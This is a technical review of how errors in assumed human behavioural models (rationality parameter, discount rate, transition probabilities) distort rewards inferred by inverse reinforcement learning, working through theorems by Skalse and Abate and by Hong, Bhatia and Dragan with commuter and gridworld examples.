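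Under any of the standard models, a wrong transition function can also distort the inferred reward. So can a wrong discount rate, unless the person's actions have no influence on which state comes next. Suppose the commuter discounts at γ = 0.9 and the learner assumes γ = 0.5. The learner needs rewards that make the café route worth 5.6. A reward of 9 for the stop at the café and −6.8 for the walk would fit every morning's choice, because 9 − 0.5 × 6.8 = 5.6. But at the commuter's own discount rate, these rewards make the route worth only 9 − 0.9 × 6.8 = 2.88. That is less than the 5 for the train, so the inferred reward implies that the commuter should take the train.

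How much this matters depends on how the reward is used. If a Boltzmann learner also plans with γ = 0.5 in the same environment, it still picks the café, because its two errors cancel. The inferred reward causes problems when someone uses it with the correct discount rate or reads it as a description of what the commuter likes. Skalse and Abate were surprised by this sensitivity, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely establish afterwards which γ a person used. Many people may not have a single γ. Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that their discount rate changes with the length of the delay.

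The 2023 theorems use the same test for all of these errors, which is whether two rewards agree exactly. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly the right policies, but they left the question open.

### A constant error in β

A wrong β is the only error in a Boltzmann learner that is acceptable under both standards. If the person's β is 0.5 in every state and the learner assumes 1, it infers exactly half of every reward, up to changes that don't affect the policy order. Ranking policies therefore doesn't require the correct β.

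The learner does need to know β if something else fixes the scale of the reward. Suppose an app can reserve the commuter's table at the café, which ensures that they go there instead of taking the train, at a cost equivalent to 0.4 units of reward. The café route is better by 0.6, so the reservation is worth making on a morning when the commuter would otherwise have taken the train. If the app assumes a β twice as high as the true one, it infers a gap of 0.3, which is less than the cost, and doesn't reserve.

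Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine a different case in which the scale matters. Their learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, so that the inferred reward will also work in other environments. It assumes maximum causal entropy with a known inverse temperature η, which equals 1/α and plays the role of β. In an appendix, Villin and colleagues ask what happens if the expert's real value, ηᴱ, is different. The expert then behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward is ηᴱ/η times the true one. By the learner's standards such an expert looks slightly suboptimal, and the apparent loss is at most

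(ηᴱ/η − 1)² × C,

where C depends on how strongly the expert's policy responds to changes in the reward. An error of 20% in η gives a bound of 0.04 × C, and an error of 10% gives only 0.01 × C. They also prove that the policy learned from the inferred reward can inherit this loss, and that further demonstrations don't remove it.

This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong α leaves the policy order intact, because the loss that Villin and colleagues measure includes the model's bonus for acting unpredictably. If the commuter's morning is a single choice between rewards of 5.6 and 5, with ηᴱ = 1.2 and the learner assuming η = 1, the commuter goes to the café on 67% of mornings rather than the predicted 65%. Their average reward is 5.40, higher than the predicted 5.39, but they appear to lose 0.0016 once the learner adds its bonus for randomness. With ηᴱ = 1.4, the apparent loss is about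 four times as large. In both cases the commuter is more reliable than the learner assumes, and the inferred reward still ranks the two routes correctly.

The proof covers only very small errors. It requires the rescaled reward weights to lie within 1/R of the true ones, where R grows with η and with the square of the number of steps in a demonstration. In the paper's experiments, η is 20 and each demonstration has 100 steps, so R is 202,000. For reward weights of length 1, the maximum the paper allows, the guarantee applies only if η is correct to within about five parts in a million. The guarantee therefore has little practical use at those settings, although the squared dependence on the error is still informative.

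### Misjudging β with little data

The theorems assume unlimited data. With a short record, β also determines how much a Bayesian learner trusts each observation. Suppose again that the learner has two equally likely hypotheses, a gap of 0.6 in favour of the café and a gap of 0.6 in favour of the train, and that the commuter really prefers the café with β = 1. The commuter takes the train at least twice in 29% of three-morning records. The table shows how strongly learners with different assumptions believe the wrong hypothesis after such a record, and how they fare with a long, typical record.

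| Assumed β | Belief that the train is better, after two train mornings and one café morning | Odds that the café is better, after 65 café mornings and 35 train mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | About 8,100 to 1 |
| 1 | 65% | About 66 million to 1 |
| 5 | 95% | Over 10³⁸ to 1 |

A learner that assumes too low a β is still nearly certain after a hundred mornings, so the error does little harm here. Assuming too high a β makes the learner confident from one unlucky morning. For a Bayesian learner, halving β is equivalent to keeping β the same and starting with a prior that expects rewards half as large, so a low β works like a more cautious prior.

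In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that supports the same conclusion. They simulated demonstrators in gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares, using four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal. For each demonstrator, they trained their Bayesian learner assuming each of the four values, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and repeated everything with 30 random seeds. They compared the probability that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true one. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that slightly underestimating β is safer than overestimating it.

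This is weaker evidence about the inferred rewards than it may appear, because the probability that a learner gives to an action depends directly on the assumed β as well as on the inferred reward, and the score doesn't separate the two. The experiment also appears in supplementary material that reviewers may not have checked. Still, the result agrees with the calculation above, and it is relevant to practice because the paper's other experiments gave the learner the true β, which nobody can do for a real person.

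### When β changes with the situation

The theorem on policy order requires β to be the same in every state, and a small example shows why. Suppose a person gives feature x a weight of 1 and feature y a weight of 2. They judge x calmly, with β = 1, and y in a rush, with β = 0.25. Each choice is between two options that are identical except that one has an extra unit of the feature being judged. The person picks the better option σ(1 × 1) = 73% of the time for x and σ(0.25 × 2) = 62% of the time for y. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout takes the log odds as the weights, so it infers 1 for x and 0.5 for y.

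The person would give up to two units of x for one unit of y, but the learner infers that they would give up at most half a unit. When choosing for the person between one unit of y and one and a half units of x, it picks the x, although the y is worth 2 to them and the x only 1.5. It makes the same mistake for any amount of x between half a unit and two units.

The example also shows that a learner can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. The learner still infers that more x is better than less, and likewise for y, so it finds the optimal policy for the original choices. But if both choices come up equally often, the person prefers a policy that gets only the extra y to one that gets only the extra x, by 2 to 1. The inferred reward ranks the policy that gets x higher, by 1 to 0.5.

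A different constant β would not help, because it would change both weights by the same factor. Fitting a separate β to the rushed choices is not enough either. As with the prompts that differ in noise, the learner can infer only the product of β and the weight (here 0.5) from those choices, so it can't tell whether the person was hurried or cares little about y.

The learner could find out by also asking about x while the person is rushed. The person would pick the better option 56% of the time, with log odds of 0.25 rather than 1. If the person's values are the same in both situations, the rushed β must be a quarter of the calm one, so the weight of y must be 0.5/0.25 = 2.

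Variation in β does much less harm when it is unrelated to the subject of the choice than when people answer one kind of question carefully and another carelessly. Suppose a person makes half of the choices about each feature calmly and half in a rush. They pick the better option 65% of the time for x and 75% of the time for y, and the learner infers weights of 0.60 and 1.11. The ratio is 1.8 instead of 2, so the learner still gets nearly every trade-off right.

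One likely cause of such a pattern is the way people give feedback. Steering a robot arm through a task is harder than saying which of two recorded attempts looks better, so demonstrations may contain more noise than comparisons. Earlier work had usually set β to one constant for all kinds of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2023), Ghosal and colleagues argued for estimating it from data separately for each kind, and they too found that overestimating β could do serious damage. Such an estimate needs a reference point, such as a few tasks that the person performs with a goal the learner already knows. The frequency of mistakes on those tasks reveals β directly, but the learner must then assume that the person will be equally careful when pursuing their own goals.

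## A small bias that ruins the inference, and a condition that prevents it

The 2023 theorems identify errors in a behavioural model that do no harm, but they don't measure how much harm other small errors can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, but that a condition called strong log-concavity limits the reward error.

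Hong and colleagues describe a reward by a list of parameters θ, such as the weights on several features. The person's true parameters are θ\*, and the learner infers the θ′ under which its assumed model makes the record most probable. The error in the reward is the squared distance between θ′ and θ\*. They measure the error in the model as a divergence between the real and the assumed policy, in two ways. The worst-case divergence is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state and for any θ, including rewards that the person doesn't have. The weighted divergence uses only θ\* and averages the KL divergence over the states the person visits.

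### Altering the person where the data fall

The discouraging result, Theorem 2, applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set. However small a divergence one allows, there is a person whose worst-case divergence from the model is smaller still, and for whom every recorded action is the most probable one, yet the squared error is more than half the largest possible in the parameter range. (The half is slightly too strong. If θ runs from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25. About a quarter of the maximum is always possible.)

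The learner fits its model to a fixed record of actions and infers θ′. The proof then takes a θ\* far from θ′ and constructs a person who would behave exactly as the model predicts for every other θ. At θ\*, the person differs from the model only in being more likely to choose actions within tiny intervals around the recorded ones. This makes θ\* the best explanation of the record under the true model. Narrowing the intervals makes the divergence between the person's policy and the model's as small as desired.

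Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice of a number a between 0 and 1. The reward is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ), where θ also lies between 0 and 1. A person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers, and a person with θ near 1 prefers high ones. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Suppose it sees one choice, 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. (The paper uses a choice of exactly 1, but there the formula gives a reward of 0 for every θ below 1, so the example needs a slightly lower number.)

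Now suppose that people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk. They choose as the model predicts, except that they are ten times as likely to pick a number within half a millionth of 0.99. This raises their probability density at 0.99 from 0.59 to 5.9. For all other values of θ, the density there is at most 1.57, so a learner that knew about the quirk would infer a θ below 0.001. The learner that doesn't know is wrong by almost the whole range, even though the KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.000008. (The paper uses a factor of a billion, which requires an even narrower interval, but ten is enough.)

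The example is contrived because the quirk is placed exactly where the recorded data fall. A person with this quirk picks a number in the interval about six times in a million. From a thousand of their choices, the learner would almost certainly see only the ordinary pattern, which leans towards low numbers, and would infer a low θ. The theorem requires each recorded action to be the most probable one, but in a continuous range a person may almost never take even the most probable action. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both problems and consider such a case unlikely in practice.

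The construction also fails if the person has only finitely many actions. The most probable of five actions has a probability of at least 20%, so a person can't come to favour it without a noticeable change in policy. If the divergence is tiny for every θ, the real and assumed models give the record nearly the same probability at every θ. The true θ\* must then fit the record almost as well as θ′ does under the learner's model. A large error is then possible only if parameters far apart fit the record almost equally well.

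### Brittleness in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians had already found this kind of instability in Bayesian inference. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, call an inference brittle if arbitrarily small changes to the model or the prior can move its conclusion anywhere in the possible range. In their example, a statistician estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 after observing a single value, 0.5. Two models are the same except that the second makes values in a narrow gap around 0.5 a billion times less likely, unless its parameter is at least 0.999. Before the observation, both models put the mean at about 0.5. Afterwards, the first model's estimate is still about 0.5, but the second's is close to 1, because only parameters of at least 0.999 make the observation reasonably likely. The example by Hong and colleagues works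 the same way, with a spike in place of a gap.

Here too, the problem requires continuous data. A longer paper by the same group, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), notes that conclusions are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, there is a 91% chance that it is the one that always lands heads. Now suppose the "fair" coins really land heads 49% of the time, but a statistician believes they are exactly fair and that the bag holds 100 coins. The correct probability is 92.5%, and the statistician would calculate 91.2%.

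One objection is that the worst model depends on the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst cases in Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so accepting the objection would mean rejecting the whole method. That reply is fair if the aim is to find out how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's assumptions. It is less convincing for reward inference, because a person's biases don't depend on which of their actions a learner later records.

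Owhadi and colleagues also argue that the capacity to learn from data makes inference less robust. Suppose a statistician wants the probability that an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 is at least 0.75, and knows only that its mean is expected to be 0.375. Before any data, the estimate can't exceed 50%. If every candidate distribution gives the data the same probability, the estimate is robust, but only because the data can't change it. If the candidates may differ from a reference distribution by a factor of up to 1.1 on each observation, these small differences compound as data accumulate. With very precise measurements, the highest possible estimate is 87% after ten observations and over 99.9% after fifty.

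Whether Bayesian inference is brittle also depends on how one measures a change to the model. Owhadi and colleagues compare the predicted distributions over all possible data for each parameter. By this measure, a change confined to a narrow interval of data is small even if the actual observation falls inside that interval. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, instead measures the difference between the log-likelihoods of the observed data, averaged over the prior. If the likelihoods are bounded, the posterior changes by at most a constant times this difference.

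In the number example, the quirk changes the log-likelihood of observing 0.99 by ln 10, but only for one in a thousand values of θ, so the average change is 0.0023. With a uniform prior, accounting for the quirk raises the posterior probability that θ is below 0.001 from 0.07% to 0.7%. The best-fitting θ moves from one end of the range to the other, but a Bayesian learner's conclusion hardly changes. The paper's factor of a billion would change the Bayesian conclusion too. This is consistent with Sprungk's result because his constant grows with the height of the altered likelihood.

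The constant also grows as the posterior becomes more concentrated. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, proved lower bounds which show that more concentrated posteriors are in general more sensitive to errors in the likelihood, so this growth is not just the result of a loose estimate. A Bayesian learner therefore tends to become more sensitive to errors in its behavioural model as it becomes more confident.

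### A bound on the error

To guarantee a small error, a condition must prevent parameters far apart from fitting the record almost equally well. Strong log-concavity does this by requiring that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downward by at least a fixed amount c > 0 everywhere. For every state, every action and any two parameters θ₁ and θ₂,

ln π(a | s; θ₂) ≤ ln π(a | s; θ₁) + g · (θ₂ − θ₁) − (c/2) × ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖²,

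where g is the slope at θ₁. (The paper prints the difference in the middle term the wrong way round.) The person in the number example violates this condition. Their density at 0.99 is 5.9 for θ below 0.001, drops to 0.59 just above that, and then rises to 1.57 as θ approaches 1.

The encouraging result, Theorem 3, states that if both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave, then

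expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × weighted policy divergence.

With unlimited data, a short proof requires no condition on the person. Let π be the assumed model, and let M(θ) be the average of ln π(a | s; θ) over the states the person visits and the actions they take.

1. The inferred θ′ is where M is highest. Since M is an average of functions that curve downward by at least c, it does so too. Moving from its highest point to θ\* therefore lowers M by at least (c/2) × ‖θ′ − θ\*‖².
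2. M(θ) equals a constant minus the divergence between the real policy and the one the model predicts for θ. So M(θ′) − M(θ\*) is the divergence at θ\* minus the divergence at θ′.
3. The divergence at θ′ can't be negative, so M(θ′) − M(θ\*) is at most the divergence at θ\*, which is the weighted policy divergence.

Combining the first and last steps gives the bound. This version excludes the number example because it averages over everything the person does, and the person almost never picks a number near 0.99.

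It also requires less of the assumed model, because only the average M has to curve downward, not the log-probability of each action. For example, a renter may have separate weights on quiet and light. If two apartments are equally light, the log-probability of choosing either one doesn't depend on the weight on light, so it doesn't curve in that direction. Hong and colleagues' condition therefore fails for every such choice. But if other pairs of apartments differ in light, M curves in both directions and the bound still holds.

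The published proof has a gap. It uses an upper bound equal to the divergence at θ\* minus the average of ln(real probability / assumed probability) at θ′. The proof drops this average by treating it as a KL divergence, which can't be negative. But the actions in the average come from a person with parameters θ\*, not θ′, so it isn't a KL divergence and can be negative. If it is negative, subtracting it raises the bound, so the proof can't drop it.

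The paper also assumes that θ\* is always the best fit to the record under the true model, which is rarely the case for a short record of random choices. Under this assumption, if the learner's model is exactly right, the divergence is zero and the theorem implies a perfect inference from even a handful of choices. The result is therefore best understood as describing the error that remains when data are plentiful.

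### How tight the bound is

We can test the bound on the person who prefers B to C by 4 and answers 2% of questions at random. Suppose the learner considers values of the gap, θ, between −5 and 5. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the log-probability ln σ(θ) curves downward at the rate σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). This rate is lowest at the ends of the range, which gives c = 0.0066. The policy divergence is 0.0023, so the squared error is at most 0.68. The learner actually infers 3.56 instead of 4, a squared error of 0.19.

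The same calculation for other gaps and ranges gives very different results:

| True gap | Range considered | c | Policy divergence | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 2 | 0.105 | 0.00005 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | −5 to 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0023 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −10 to 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0023 | 100 | 0.19 |
| 8 | −10 to 10 | 0.000045 | 0.025 | 1,100 | 11.8 |

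The bound is fairly tight when the range includes only choices that are reasonably even. As choices approach certainty, c shrinks towards zero, and extending the range by one unit at each end multiplies the bound by about 2.7. If the range has no limits, c is zero and there is no bound. In the last row, the bound is useless because no squared error in that range can exceed 400. The actual error is also large there, since the learner infers 4.56 instead of 8, although the policy divergence is only 0.025.

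The third row differs from the second only in the range the learner considers, so some of the looseness is avoidable. The proof needs only the curvature between θ′ and θ\*. The curvature is at least 0.018 between 3.56 and 4, and using that value would reduce the bound from 0.68 to 0.26, but this would require knowing roughly where θ\* is.

The example also shows the gap in the published proof. The term that the proof drops is −0.0014 here, which is not negligible compared with a divergence of 0.0023.

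The published theorem doesn't cover this person, because they aren't strongly log-concave. They pick every option at least 1% of the time, however bad it is. As an option's value falls, its log-probability levels off at ln 0.01, whereas the condition requires it to fall faster and faster. Hong and colleagues motivate the condition by pointing out that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate will never make them prefer vanilla. This person fits that description but violates the condition, so the condition is stronger than this motivation suggests. The version of the theorem for unlimited data does cover them, because it places no condition on the person.

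### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Theorem 3 converts a policy divergence into an error in the reward, but it doesn't give the size of the divergence for a particular bias. Hong and colleagues derive bounds on that divergence for two biases. In both cases, the person and the model of the person choose actions using the soft values of maximum causal entropy with α = 1. They differ in their beliefs about what actions lead to in one case, and in their discount rates in the other.

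Corollary 4 covers false beliefs. One example is the illusion of control, in which people underestimate the role of chance. The paper represents it by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. With n = 2, a commuter whose train is on time 80% of the time believes that the figure is 94%. Let Δ be the largest total difference, over all states and actions, between the transition probabilities the person believes in and those the learner assumes they believe in. For the commuter's train it is 0.28. Then

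weighted policy divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × Rmax × Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where Rmax is the largest possible size of a single reward.

Corollary 5 covers short-sightedness. If the person discounts at γ\* and the learner assumes γ′, then

weighted policy divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × Rmax × |γ′ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ\*)).

Both corollaries show that the divergence disappears as the bias does, but their numerical bounds are extremely loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, an assumed discount rate of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, Corollary 5 gives a bound of 2 × 5 × 3 × 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.03) = 500. The assumed model gives every action a probability of at least e⁻³⁰² in this setting, so the divergence can't exceed 302 whatever the person does, and the bound of 500 excludes nothing. With the same actions and rewards and a discount rate of 0.98, Corollary 4 gives a bound of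 1,500 for an error of one percentage point in a single chance of success (Δ = 0.02).

The bound can be much larger than the real divergence, as it is for the commuter choosing between the train and the café. If the commuter discounts at 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89, the café route is worth 5.6 to the commuter but 5.56 under the learner's model. The policy divergence is about 0.0002, while Corollary 5 allows up to 18. This is partly because the bound is proportional to the error in γ, while the real divergence is proportional to the square of that error when the error is small. The bound therefore becomes relatively looser as the model improves.

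### Where the condition fails

Hong and colleagues give an example of a policy that isn't log-concave. A person stands in the centre of a 3 × 3 grid, and the probability that they go up is proportional to exp(max(θ, 10 − θ)), as if that direction led to two goals worth θ and 10 − θ. If the only alternative is a move worth 6, going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. The person goes up 98% of the time when θ is 0 or 10, but 27% of the time when θ is 5. Observing them go up 98% of the time is therefore consistent with both θ = 0 and θ = 10, and a tiny error in the learner's model may determine which it infers.

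This can easily happen in tasks with several steps. An action is worth as much as the best plan that begins with it, so the same first step may appeal to people with very different goals. If each plan's value is linear in θ, the best plan's value is the maximum of several linear functions, which bends upward rather than downward.

Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity a "rather opaque condition" and object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it normally holds. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues concede that this assumption is strong but treat it as a separate issue from misspecification. The two issues are connected, because strong log-concavity cannot hold if two different parameters give the same policy. It would make every action more probable at the midpoint between the two parameters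 than at either of them, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one at every parameter.

The condition therefore fails for the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models whenever the learner can assign any reward to each transition, because potential shaping always gives another reward with the same policy. This is why Corollary 5 is consistent with the earlier example in which a learner with the wrong discount rate inferred a reward that favoured the train. The commuter's choices determine only one combination of the rewards for the café stop and the walk, so M is flat in one direction, c is zero, and Theorem 3 gives no bound. If the learner infers a single number, such as the reward for the stop when it already knows the reward for the walk, a small error in γ leads to a small error in the inferred reward.

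Skalse and Abate also object, as described earlier, that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. Hong and colleagues chose it because they wanted a result that doesn't depend on where the learner will use the reward. They argue that performance can't be bounded without knowing the new environment, since some environments greatly amplify small errors. But the measure can mislead even in the original environment. In the last row of the table, the squared error is 11.8 and the learner still picks the right option. If the learner inferred a gap of −0.1 instead of 0.1, the squared error would be only 0.04, but it would pick the wrong option.

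## Nearly identical behaviour from opposite rewards

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate studied the same question as Hong and colleagues, but measured the error in the inferred reward by STARC distance, which compares how two rewards rank policies. Their results are much more pessimistic. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behaviour, the discount rate or the transition probabilities can rule out any useful guarantee about the inferred reward.

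### Allowing a small error

Under the 2023 theorems, an inferred reward was correct only if it was exactly equivalent to the true one. The 2024 paper allows an error of up to ε. The learner's model f is ε-robust to the person's real model g if the two meet the four conditions given earlier, except that rewards that had to be equivalent can now be up to ε apart. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the inferred reward R₁ must be within ε of the true reward R₂. Any two rewards for which f predicts the same policy must also be within ε of each other. With ε = 0, this is the earlier test for policy order.

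Theorem 1 extends the earlier lemma in the same way. It covers the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, under which two rewards give the same policy only if the distance between them is 0. Such a model f is ε-robust to a different model g if and only if

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

for some transformation t that moves each reward by a distance of at most ε. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward.

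Suppose a person values three actions at 0, 1 and 2, and ε is 0.1. The transformation may then change the middle value to anything between 0.65 and 1.35. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that the person takes the three actions 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If the middle action were worth 1.35, the prediction would be 8%, 31% and 60%. A shift of seven percentage points in this direction is therefore acceptable. (For small ε, the general limit on t in the conference paper is about half of what it should be, because the calculation leaves out the halving in the definition of STARC distance. Skalse and Abate give the right formula in their longer 2024 paper.)

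The optimality model also does badly on this test, because the rewards (0, 1.9, 2) and (1.9, 0, 2) have the same best action but are 0.84 apart. The model therefore can't be ε-robust for any ε below 0.84, whatever the person does. Almost every environment has such a threshold.

### Small changes in behaviour

Theorem 1 describes the acceptable errors exactly but does not directly show whether a nearly correct model is good enough. Suppose that for every possible reward, the person's real policy is within δ of the one the model predicts. By Theorem 2, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true one if and only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart under the model.

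The proof has two cases. If the model has this property, the learner infers a reward R′ whose predicted policy equals the real one. The real policy is within δ of the policy predicted for the true reward, so R′ must be within ε of the true reward. If the model lacks the property, there are two rewards more than ε apart whose predicted policies are within δ of each other. People could then behave as the model predicts, except that those with either of these rewards follow the policy predicted for the other. They would never depart from the model by more than δ, but the learner could infer either reward when the other is the true one.

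Theorem 3 states that no continuous behavioural model has this property for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy, which is true of both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who chooses between two actions with values of +0.01 and −0.01 will pick the first 50.5% of the time. Reversing the values lowers this to 49.5%. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, the largest possible.

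A minor habit can turn one of these policies into the other. Suppose a person slightly prefers the first option, but the second always appears on the left, and 2% of the time they take the left option without looking. They then choose the first option 49.5% of the time, and the learner infers that they prefer the second.

Limited data can have the same effect. Even with the correct model, a learner would need about 27,000 choices to have a 95% chance of inferring the right preference from a true rate of 50.5%. Theorem 3 is therefore partly about near-ties, which are difficult for any learner.

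How much harm this does depends on the person's true β. If it is 1, the person is almost indifferent, and choosing the wrong option for them gives them only 0.02 less reward. Skalse and Abate call the example "not too concerning by itself" because they expect rewards so close to zero to be rare. But a person with values of +10 and −10 and a β of 0.001 also chooses the first action 50.5% of the time. This person has a strong preference but acts almost at random, and the wrong option gives them 20 less reward.

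Requiring every reward to have a minimum size doesn't exclude the example, because potential shaping can make any reward large without affecting behaviour. Suppose both actions end the task. Setting the potential of the starting state to −100 and that of the end state to 0 adds 100 to the reward for each action, so the two rewards become (100.01, 99.99) and (99.99, 100.01). Each has a length of about 141, but the difference between its two action values is unchanged, so the person still chooses the first action 50.5% of the time under one reward and 49.5% under the other. The distance between the two rewards is still 1. Theorem 3 covers both a minimum size and scaling every reward to the same length, because it holds for any set that contains all rewards of some fixed length.

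A minimum difference between the action values would help. If they differ by at least 0.5, the model predicts that the person picks the better option at least 62% of the time, so only an error of more than 12 percentage points could reverse the inferred preference. But very large differences can also let a tiny error mislead the learner. For example, the rewards (0, 50, 100) and (50, 0, 100) are a distance of 0.5 apart, yet both predict that the person practically always takes the third action. The learner therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit on the length that remains after removing shaping and S'-redistribution. Within such limits, a small enough change in a Boltzmann policy can cause only a small error in the reward.

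In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate prove that a continuous model whose predictions don't depend on the scale of the reward must predict the same behaviour for every reward. Shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the predicted policy unchanged, so by continuity that policy must equal the one predicted for a reward of zero. A useful model must therefore either change its prediction abruptly at the point of indifference, as the optimality model does, or predict nearly identical behaviour for weak preferences in opposite directions.

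### A slightly wrong discount rate

Theorem 4 shows that a nearly correct discount rate need not give a nearly correct reward, a question the 2023 theorems had left open. If the learner assumes γ₁ and the person discounts at a different rate γ₂, the learner isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close the two rates are. The theorem applies to every model whose predicted policy doesn't change under potential shaping, including all three standard models. Its only condition on the environment is that actions affect the next state in at least one state.

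A learner could achieve an error of 0.5 by ignoring the data and concluding that the person is indifferent between all policies. If the discount rate is even slightly wrong, the learner cannot guarantee a smaller error over the full set of rewards.

Skalse and Abate explain the result with three states, arranged like the commuter's journey. The person can go straight from the first state to the last or take a detour through the second. Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.9. Adding 90 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracting 100 from the second leaves the detour's value unchanged, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. This is potential shaping of size 100, so it doesn't change the predicted behaviour. At a discount rate of 0.95, the same change lowers the detour's value by 5, because 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5.

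Now suppose the commuter's discount factor is actually 0.95. Stopping at the café is worth 2, the walk from there is worth 4, and the train is worth 5. The café route is therefore worth 2 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.8, which is 0.8 more than the train. The learner, assuming a factor of 0.9, can explain this preference with rewards of 2.2 for the stop and 4 for the walk. Rewards of 92.2 and −96 would explain it equally well. At the commuter's real discount factor, the café route is worth 6 under the first pair, which is still better than the train, but only 1 under the second, which is worse.

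With a smaller error in the discount rate, the learner can still make the same mistake, but only by inferring larger rewards. The table shows how large the rewards must be to lower the detour's value by 5 if the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.9.

| Real discount rate | Change to first leg | Change to second leg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +90 | −100 |
| 0.91 | +450 | −500 |
| 0.901 | +4,500 | −5,000 |

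The proof of Theorem 4 uses a reward made entirely of shaping. Let R† be +95 for the first leg, −100 for the second and 0 for the direct route. At the commuter's rate of 0.95, both routes are worth 0 under R† and under −R†, so a person with either reward behaves the same way. At 0.9, the detour is worth 5 under R† and −5 under −R†, and the distance between the two rewards at that rate is 1. The learner sees the same behaviour in both cases and may infer the same reward. By the triangle inequality, that reward is at least 0.5 away from either R† or −R†.

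This argument works whenever we measure the distance at a discount rate other than the person's. At the person's own rate, the learner fails for a different reason. The learner's model predicts the same policy for two rewards made of shaping at the learner's rate, although they are opposites at the person's rate. This violates the condition on rewards with the same predicted policy, which involves only the learner's model. Both failures occur because behaviour at one discount rate doesn't determine how a person's reward ranks policies at another. Theorem 4 is therefore as much about transferring a reward between discount rates as about misspecification.

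The argument also depends on how large the inferred rewards can be. Suppose the rewards in the commuter's journey are known to lie between −10 and 10, and the learner infers that the café route is better by 0.8 at a rate of 0.9. At 0.95, the inferred advantage becomes 0.8 plus 0.05 times the reward for the walk. Since that reward can't be lower than −10, the café route is still better by at least 0.3. With these limits, a reversal is possible only for people closer to indifference, whose inferred advantage at 0.9 is below 0.5.

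Such limits matter because nobody knows a person's discount rate precisely. Skalse and Abate cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Percoco and Nijkamp as evidence that published estimates vary widely.

### Slightly wrong transition probabilities

Theorem 5 is the same result for transition probabilities. It covers every model whose predicted policy doesn't change under S'-redistribution, which again includes the three standard models. If the learner's transition function differs from the person's, even for a single action in a single state, the learner isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

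For example, suppose the learner believes the commuter's train is on time 80% of the time. Adding 20 to the reward for arriving on time and subtracting 80 from the reward for arriving late changes the expected reward by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0, so the learner can't tell whether to make this change. If the train is really on time 81% of the time, the change raises the expected reward by 0.81 × 20 − 0.19 × 80 = 1. With the original rewards of 6 and 1, the train was worth 5.05, less than the 5.6 for the café route at a discount rate of 0.9. It is now worth 6.05, so an error of one percentage point in the transition probabilities is enough to reverse the ranking.

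Skalse and Abate also describe a person walking on a grid whose edges wrap around. The learner believes that the ground is firm, so that a step to the right always leads one square to the right. In fact the ground is slippery, and a step to the right leads straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with a probability of one third. Steps in the other directions slip in the same way. One pair of rewards that fits their description is:

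| Actual movement | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, a step to the right has an expected reward of 1 under both R₁ and R₂, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. A step to the left has an expected reward of −1 under both, and steps up and down have 0. A person with R₁ therefore behaves identically to a person with R₂. On firm ground, diagonal movements never occur, so the two rewards are exact opposites, with R₁ favouring steps to the right and R₂ steps to the left.

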